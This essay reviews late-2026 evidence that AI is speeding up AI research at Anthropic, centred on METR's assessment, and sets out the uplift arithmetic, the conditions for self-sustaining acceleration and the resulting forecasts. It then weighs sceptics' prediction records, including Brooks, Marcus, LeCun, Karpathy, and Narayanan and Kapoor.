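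## The 2026 finding that AI is speeding up AI research

*AI 2027* revised its dates in November 2026 mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The assessment concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably because of help from AI. Most earlier evidence of this kind came from staff surveys or counts of code, but METR could also use the models' test scores, including some that Anthropic had not released.

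Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

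### Two years of progress in one

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark measures several years of progress poorly, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them. The index combines many benchmarks by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Each tenfold increase in training compute has added roughly the same number of points, so gaining points twice as fast is like doubling the growth rate of effective compute.

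METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on an estimate of about 2 and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR has not established which explanation is right.

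The choice of baseline could also matter. In April, Epoch AI found that two lines fitted its index best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, before companies sold reasoning models, so part of the later speedup may come from the switch to them. However, the first reasoning models also brought a one-off jump in scores, which would have made the baseline steeper. METR says an unusually slow historical rate is one way its conclusion could be wrong.

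Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that outsiders who look only at released models could reasonably conclude that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The newer internal models make that conclusion hard to defend, and they raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. All these scores are for well-specified tasks, and the newest models are close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

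### The redacted evidence

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current speedup. It thinks other factors contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

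Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, measurements from intermediate stages of the work, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to say what kinds of evidence were missing, and it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public has to rely on METR's judgement more for the cause of the speedup than for its size.

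Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public document in August, it said that the speedup from AI was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

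The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is met when the company's overall rate of progress is twice the fastest it sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra thinks it already had. METR is slightly more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

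### From a doubling to a tenfold labor uplift

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She argued the next day that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more than that. Faster research improves only the algorithms, which are one source of growth in effective compute alongside training computation. Suppose algorithms normally account for a share s of that growth, measured in factors of ten. If training computation keeps growing at its usual rate, making overall progress g times as fast requires algorithms to improve

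1 + (g − 1) / s

times as fast. For a doubling, that is 3 times if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra's own estimate was 2.5 to 3, which she widened to between 2 and 3 because she was unsure how much of the doubling AI had caused.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute count equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the usual supply of chips, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes a labor uplift of 4 to 9 times. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the overall acceleration, with s set to one half.

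| Overall acceleration due to AI | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |

In Kwa's earlier calculation, a labor uplift of only 3.5 was enough for a doubling. That figure was lower mainly because Kwa applied the formula for research directly to overall progress, without first setting aside the part that comes from training computation.

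Cotra then allowed for diminishing returns. When research speeds up, the easy improvements run out sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold progress at its new pace. She guesses that after several months of faster progress, the required uplift is about 10, as if every researcher worked ten times as fast. That is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done per hour as one person.

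Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But that number comes from informal Slack polls in which employees used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. The best estimate from code output, by Kwa (2026), is much lower. It put the labor uplift at about 2.5 for the second quarter, which corresponds to an overall acceleration of about 1.3 in the table. Anthropic has built better models since then, but they would have had to more than double the uplift within a few months to reach the second row.

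### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound through the feedback loop that I. J. Good thought would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions under which it would compound. They focus on self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if a company adds no people or chips. They mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for full automation.

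Their condition for this, in simplified notation, is

r × u × k > 1

Here r, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute. The second factor, u, is the proportional gain in research effort from a one-point rise in Epoch AI's index, and k is the number of points the index rises when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

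Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so r is 1. Based on Epoch AI's data, k is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the uplift AI engineers report that u has been about 9 percent since coding agents came out.

Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15 percent, research becomes about three times as productive, which is enough to triple efficiency again in the same time. At 9 percent per point, research becomes only about 1.9 times as productive. That does not fully make up for better algorithms being harder to find, so the next tripling takes longer.

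The 9 percent is below the threshold, but not by enough to be reassuring. The highest of the paper's other estimates of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so the current loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. According to a chart described by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents then roughly quadrupled between July and late August. Cunningham and colleagues also think u has been rising, and they made their estimate before METR published its assessment.

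Even a loop that passes the threshold can stall. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each use half the computation, and AI nearly eliminates the computation for one of them. Training becomes about twice as efficient, but further progress depends on the part that AI has not improved. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing a new type of model. Shortages of data or chips could also stop the loop, although more capable AI brings in revenue that can pay for more of each.

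Nobody knows how much a shortage of chips would slow automated research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used ten years of data on four AI companies to try to estimate how well researchers' labor can substitute for experiment compute, but the results were inconclusive. Whitfill and Cunningham reviewed the possible bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026). They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, in its November assessment, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

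### The forecasts of 10 November

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues used it to estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put AI research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. At that time, he gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the group's forecasters thought it would likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

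They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the uplift gained from each index point | July or December 2027 |
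| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. Nearly all the methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If those estimates and reports are exaggerated, most of the dates are too early.

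The February date is the least convincing. In the median run that matched the speedup, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI's independent contributions were limited, or with Epoch AI's test, in which public models failed to invent a useful training method. Anthropic's internal models are better than the ones tested, but probably not by that much. The predicted date moved later when the forecasters also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May.

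Another problem is that keeping only the runs that match the measurement assumes the measurement is right. The model gave this result less than a 4 percent chance, which may mean that the model is wrong, but may also mean that the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but could not reach a firm conclusion.

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called a true fourfold labor uplift very unlikely and said it would radically shorten his timelines. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a report on a pilot study, said that AI agents might match people at difficult, months-long research projects in under a decade if trends held. METR's *Notes* include Kwa's February forecast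 that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research in about 2032. Technical workers who answered METR's spring survey said AI had doubled the value of their work, but they forecast only a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027.

A speedup of 1.7 would be far above Greenblatt's range, but METR would not be surprised by a speedup of 1.3, the top of that range. Mowshowitz thinks people should have revised their forecasts six weeks earlier, when Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5. People who already trusted Anthropic's statements learned less from METR than people who had discounted them.

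Many forecasters nevertheless moved their dates earlier. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who had bet against AI winning Olympiad gold, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

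Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Unless someone slows AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that when progress accelerates, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot. His odds seem more reasonable than calling it "likely", because METR's range is wide and the same forecasters have revised their dates repeatedly since 2025.

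The forecasts' assumption of no substantial slowdown may not hold. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow its work, while METR's staff were still at Anthropic.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but he became less comfortable with them as new evidence came in. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR's evidence does not justify such early dates.

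Tadepalli thinks experiment compute, the computation used to test ideas, explains much of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so it would be odd if Anthropic had not done so. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in labor uplift. He expects experiment compute to be roughly as important as AI's help.

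The factor of 1.24 accounts for only about a third of a 1.9-fold speedup on a logarithmic scale. To explain half of it, experiment compute would have to rise well beyond twice its trend. METR also saw internal compute data that is not public, and it may have considered this explanation in the redacted parts. If Anthropic bought or reassigned the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, some of the chips' effect is arguably due to AI. Still, Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend, and her estimate of the labor uplift is too high if it rose above trend.

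His next objection concerns the size of the labor uplift. In his earlier explainer, Tadepalli had used an uplift of 7, which gave an overall acceleration of about 1.6. He now thinks 7 is implausible, because Anthropic would then prefer losing 91 percent of its experiment compute to losing its best AI. The 91 percent follows from Greenblatt's formula, in which research output is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

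A labor uplift of 7 multiplies the first term by 2.9, and cutting compute to 9 percent divides the second term by 2.9. The company would therefore do as well with the uplift and 9 percent of its compute as it would with all of its compute and no uplift. By a similar calculation, Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree with either statement.

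When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to use the company's best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30 percent of compute reduces output by about 15 percent, which a labor uplift of 1.34 would offset. The headcount answer also implies an uplift of about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that an uplift of this size would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true uplift to be higher, but not much higher.

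The total uplift from AI must be larger than 1.3, because comparing the best AI with GPT-5.2 leaves out whatever help researchers already got from the older model. But METR's speedup is also relative to recent progress, so most of the gap remains. OpenAI's researchers may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's, or they may have underestimated how much they would miss the newer models. Neither explanation seems likely to account for the difference between 1.3 and 7. The OpenAI question is probably the better one, because people have to name something they would sacrifice. Tadepalli also suspects that asking for a multiple leads to high answers, since few people who say "12 times" would claim to be 1,100 percent more productive. He finished his review of METR's assessment in eight hours instead of a working week, a fivefold speedup, but he does not think AI speeds up all his work that much.

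His third argument is Google DeepMind's recovery. Six months earlier, its best public model was far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and many people, including Tadepalli, no longer considered it a serious competitor. If AI's help with research were decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. Instead, DeepMind's new Gemini models score about as well as its rivals' on many benchmarks, even though its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

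This is moderate evidence against a self-reinforcing lead, but weaker evidence about whether AI speeds up research at all. A company that is behind can catch up by hiring people, spending more or adopting methods that others have shown to work. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind. DeepMind may also have a large uplift of its own, and its recovery would then be consistent with an acceleration across the industry.

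He also finds the public reaction suspiciously one-sided. Some people wrote that METR's assessment made them feel physically ill, and he thinks forecasters moved their dates too quickly. He may be right, but how forecasters reacted has no bearing on how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

Tadepalli's remaining objection would hold even if METR were right about everything. Lifland and colleagues treat the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as more AI research, so anything that speeds up the research also brings the second milestone closer. People with long timelines usually dispute this because they expect AI to need data from law, medicine, management and other fields, which faster AI research may not provide. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at one AI company and did not test whether that progress carries over to other fields.

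Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility. In their model, the loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, so it could sustain itself while broader abilities and the economy grow at their usual pace. Epoch AI's results provide some evidence of such a split. It found clear acceleration on three measures, including its main index, but none on a fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

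Tadepalli concludes that someone who expected AI to stall outside research has no reason to change their mind. This goes slightly too far, because a superhuman AI researcher might find ways to learn law or medicine from much less data. But the group's 35 to 65 percent probability of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 depends on that happening within months, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about how long it would take.

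## Predictions that AI would be slow

Tadepalli objects to a single year, 2027. Other sceptics have forecast slow progress for much longer, and some of their dates have passed. Many of their predictions have the form "not before 2028", which is wrong only if the event comes early. The State of AI Report's predictions have the opposite weakness, since they are wrong if the event comes late. A forecaster can easily build a good record by denying that unlikely things will happen soon. Predictions with a deadline, or that most people disputed at the time, are a better test.

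### Brooks's list of 2018

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a former MIT roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. He gave no probabilities. Most predictions have a "no earlier than" date, some have a deadline, and a few are labelled "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Most of the outcomes in the table come from Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026.

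| Prediction | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point | Not before 2032 | Arguably exists already |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
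| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, by Brooks's count |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None by mid-2026 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Missed |

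In mid-2026 Brooks settled seven predictions early. Six had "no earlier than" dates of 2027 or 2028, and all look safe. The seventh, frequent suborbital flights by 2026, failed because one of the two companies had stopped flying while it built new vehicles and the other paused its programme. Many readers in 2018 thought the list very pessimistic, so his successes carry some weight. But in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concedes that he was a little too optimistic overall. He also says his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots going on sale are in danger, because nobody has demonstrated one. A delay can't endanger a "no earlier than" date, so he seems to treat these dates partly as expectations. His dates have held up very well as lower limits, but less well as estimates of when things would happen.

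Whether the taxi predictions were right depends on what counts as driverless. Brooks originally meant cars that need no human help. Waymo's cars get guidance from remote staff, and the company pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that staff fell behind on replies, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections.

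Brooks now counts taxis with remote help toward his 50-city prediction, which still looks safe because Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove it wrong. He has not applied this relaxed standard to his 2032 prediction. If he did, that prediction would probably be wrong by at least six years, since Waymo already carries passengers around San Francisco with nobody in the front seats.

Brooks also scores his prediction of a "next big thing" generously. He admits he had no idea that it would be language models. But he predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep neural networks, as his own scorecard explains. On a literal reading, the prediction will fail at the end of 2027 unless something else appears. His good record is therefore mostly about how quickly companies deploy machines in the physical world, and is much weaker evidence about how quickly AI gains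 abilities.

### Marcus's warnings and his bet

Marcus's predictions have also been more accurate about business than about capabilities. His essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and progress did not stall. In his defense, he wanted neural networks combined with symbolic software, and many of the best systems now use tools such as Lean. But larger networks and more training also brought far more progress than his title suggested.

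His predictions for single years have been more accurate. For 2024 he expected several models at about the level of GPT-4, no GPT-5 (or a disappointing one), price wars, and no robust solution to the problem of models inventing facts. That was mostly right, although OpenAI's first reasoning model, released that September, was a bigger advance than he had expected. For 2025 he predicted that AGI would not arrive and that agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses. Coding agents were doing real work by the end of that year, so his prediction about agents holds only if programming counts as a narrow use.

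Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. He expected OpenAI to lose its lead because companies were using similar methods and data, and price wars to keep profits low. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he notes that prices are lower, competition is stronger and profits remain elusive. The cheap Chinese models that undermined Aschenbrenner's forecast of a lasting American advantage support Marcus's forecast. Calling generative AI a dud is harder to defend given how fast AI companies' revenue has grown, though growing revenue doesn't guarantee profit.

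In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The easier tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Three tasks are far harder: writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help. If AI does the other seven tasks but none of these three, Marcus wins.

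The odds also favour Marcus, who would give $2,000 to charity if he lost, while Brundage would give $20,000. Brundage needs a 91 percent chance of winning to break even, so even someone who thought he had a 90 percent chance could sensibly take Marcus's side. The bet is therefore weak evidence of what Marcus believes, but a win for Brundage would count heavily against him.

Judging by the mathematics of 2026, AI has nearly mastered one of the ten tasks, turning written proofs into code that a computer can check. But Marcus wrote in September that machines still struggle with many things that smart people usually can do, such as not making things up. The bet is still open, and he looks likely to win it unless AI improves dramatically in 2027.

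### LeCun and Karpathy on what models lack

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long argued that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no text describes what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year, so LeCun had made a mistake similar to Dreyfus's about chess.

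LeCun also had a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irreparably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1 percent per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. Reasoning models often notice their mistakes and go back. Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at a task mostly all succeed or all fail, which fits poorly with independent errors.

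Models have quickly become more reliable on long tasks, as the growth of METR's time horizons shows. But a model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work, so unreliability remains a good reason to expect slow adoption.

LeCun's other forecast has not yet reached its deadline. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use current language models as the central part of an AI system. So far, companies have grown more dependent on them. He has since left Meta to found a company that develops world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change.

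Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. He meant agents that a company could use like an employee or an intern. Agents at the time still could not use a computer well enough or remember what people taught them, and he guessed that fixing such problems would take about ten years. He drew on his experience with self-driving cars, where each extra "nine" of reliability (from 90 to 99 percent, then to 99.9) took about as much work as the one before.

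Karpathy's deadline is about 2035, but AI programming has improved faster than he suggested in the interview. In January 2026 he wrote that agents were doing about 80 percent of his coding, up from about 20 percent in November. OpenAI announced its AI research intern less than a year after the interview. If that counts as the intern he had in mind, part of his forecast was about nine years too slow. But to replace an ordinary employee, an agent would have to learn the job, and nobody has shown one that does this well.

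### Learning on the job

Patel had made the same point in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, such as one that made automatic transcripts more readable, and the experience lengthened his timelines. Employees get better at such work over months of feedback, but a model mostly starts afresh each time. Patel thought this, rather than stodgy management, was why large companies had not transformed their work with AI.

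This argument has held up well as an explanation of what AI cannot yet do in a job. Patel still considered models worse than people at almost everything in November 2026, and said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026). Six recent models also failed to meet Epoch AI's employee standard, which is consistent with the argument. But results in mathematics show that a model can make major discoveries without learning on the job, if the problem is well defined and the model can check its own work. People who predicted slow progress everywhere because models lack this ability were therefore wrong about some of the hardest intellectual work.

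### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would be adopted slowly. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and reorganizing institutions around them. They argue that rapid invention does not necessarily speed up the later steps. For example, factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years.

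Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a sepsis detection tool that seemed accurate to its developer but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly. People may also adopt AI widely without using it much. In an August 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American adults said they used generative AI, but workers used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

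Predictions that AI would take decades give no specific date, so they can only be judged on intermediate evidence, much of which supports them. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, and it has raised coding activity far more than software releases. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists. Waymo's expansion also supports the predictions, because even after its cars could drive themselves, the company faced a long process of mapping cities, hiring support staff and satisfying regulators.

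AI companies are the main exception. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that, among the tenth of its researchers who use AI most, spending on coding agents rose from around $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research work, up from under 1 percent in February. These companies face few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because their work is digital and barely regulated, and the people who use the tools also build them. Hospitals could therefore take decades to adopt AI without delaying a feedback loop in AI research.

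In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and an imminent transformation of the world as distinct beliefs. The historical precedents Narayanan and Kapoor cite are strongest against the third. But those precedents are less reliable if the first two beliefs are true, because a superintelligence might be able to redesign a factory, which electric motors could not do.

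If institutions are now holding AI back, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a model that learns on the job will still spread slowly. If missing abilities are the obstacle, as Patel argued in 2025, such a model could spread much faster than earlier technologies, because companies could hire it much as they hire people. Today's slow adoption is consistent with both explanations.

### Who changed their minds in November

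Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027. He cited METR's assessment, and progress in mathematics had also persuaded him. Toby Ord had objected that AI was proving theorems but had not shown that it could ask powerful questions or start new fields. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that make training more efficient and can test whether a method works. His example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Following the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, he argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. AI that persistently combines known ideas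 might find many such improvements.

That is a good reason to expect AI research to be easier to automate than most science. But the public models' failure in Epoch AI's training-method test is direct evidence against Patel's dates, because that task had a measurable goal.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Patel replied that general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters a new video game. He also described a study with a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in early-stage training since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the data improvements came from filtering data and generating text with AI, which researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This partly answers Tadepalli's point that AI may need new data from law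 or medicine. But the study covered public training datasets, and better filtering may not teach a model skills such as managing a hospital.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson revised his views strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. If extra AI labour had doubled the pace of progress, that would rule out the strongest claims he had seen from economists that a shortage of chips would hold research back. It would not rule out a shortage later, which he had always found more plausible. Even rejecting the economists' strongest claims depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the speedup.

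Other changes relied heavily on the same few sources. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that transformative events might be months away and that Paul Christiano's interview with Patel had pushed him further toward that view. Croxton (2026) wrote an article for the military news site Defense One about superintelligence possibly arriving in 2027, and took its headline, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, from an expert's admission. Lifland and colleagues also based their revision on METR's estimate. These people were responding to the same evidence and to each other, so their number adds little to the case. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

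Marcus stood by his warnings in November, and the early dates did not persuade Tadepalli. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, also kept much longer timelines than Patel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep accelerating research through many orders of magnitude if the supply of chips and real-world data stayed fixed.

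Erdil's timeline has nevertheless shortened a lot. In 2023 he expected AI to take 40 years, until 2063, to automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs. He now expects full automation, which is if anything a harder milestone, in 2040. His remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo will be fairly easy to score. If no such explosion happens before 2029, someone who trusted both men equally should favour Erdil by at least 8 to 5. If one does happen before then, they should favour Kokotajlo by at least 5 to 2.

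Two of Erdil's predictions can be checked sooner. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating the games would satisfy one of the tasks in Marcus's bet. Folding the laundry would be some evidence against Brooks's prediction that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, although a robot could fold shirts well and still be clumsy at nearly everything else.
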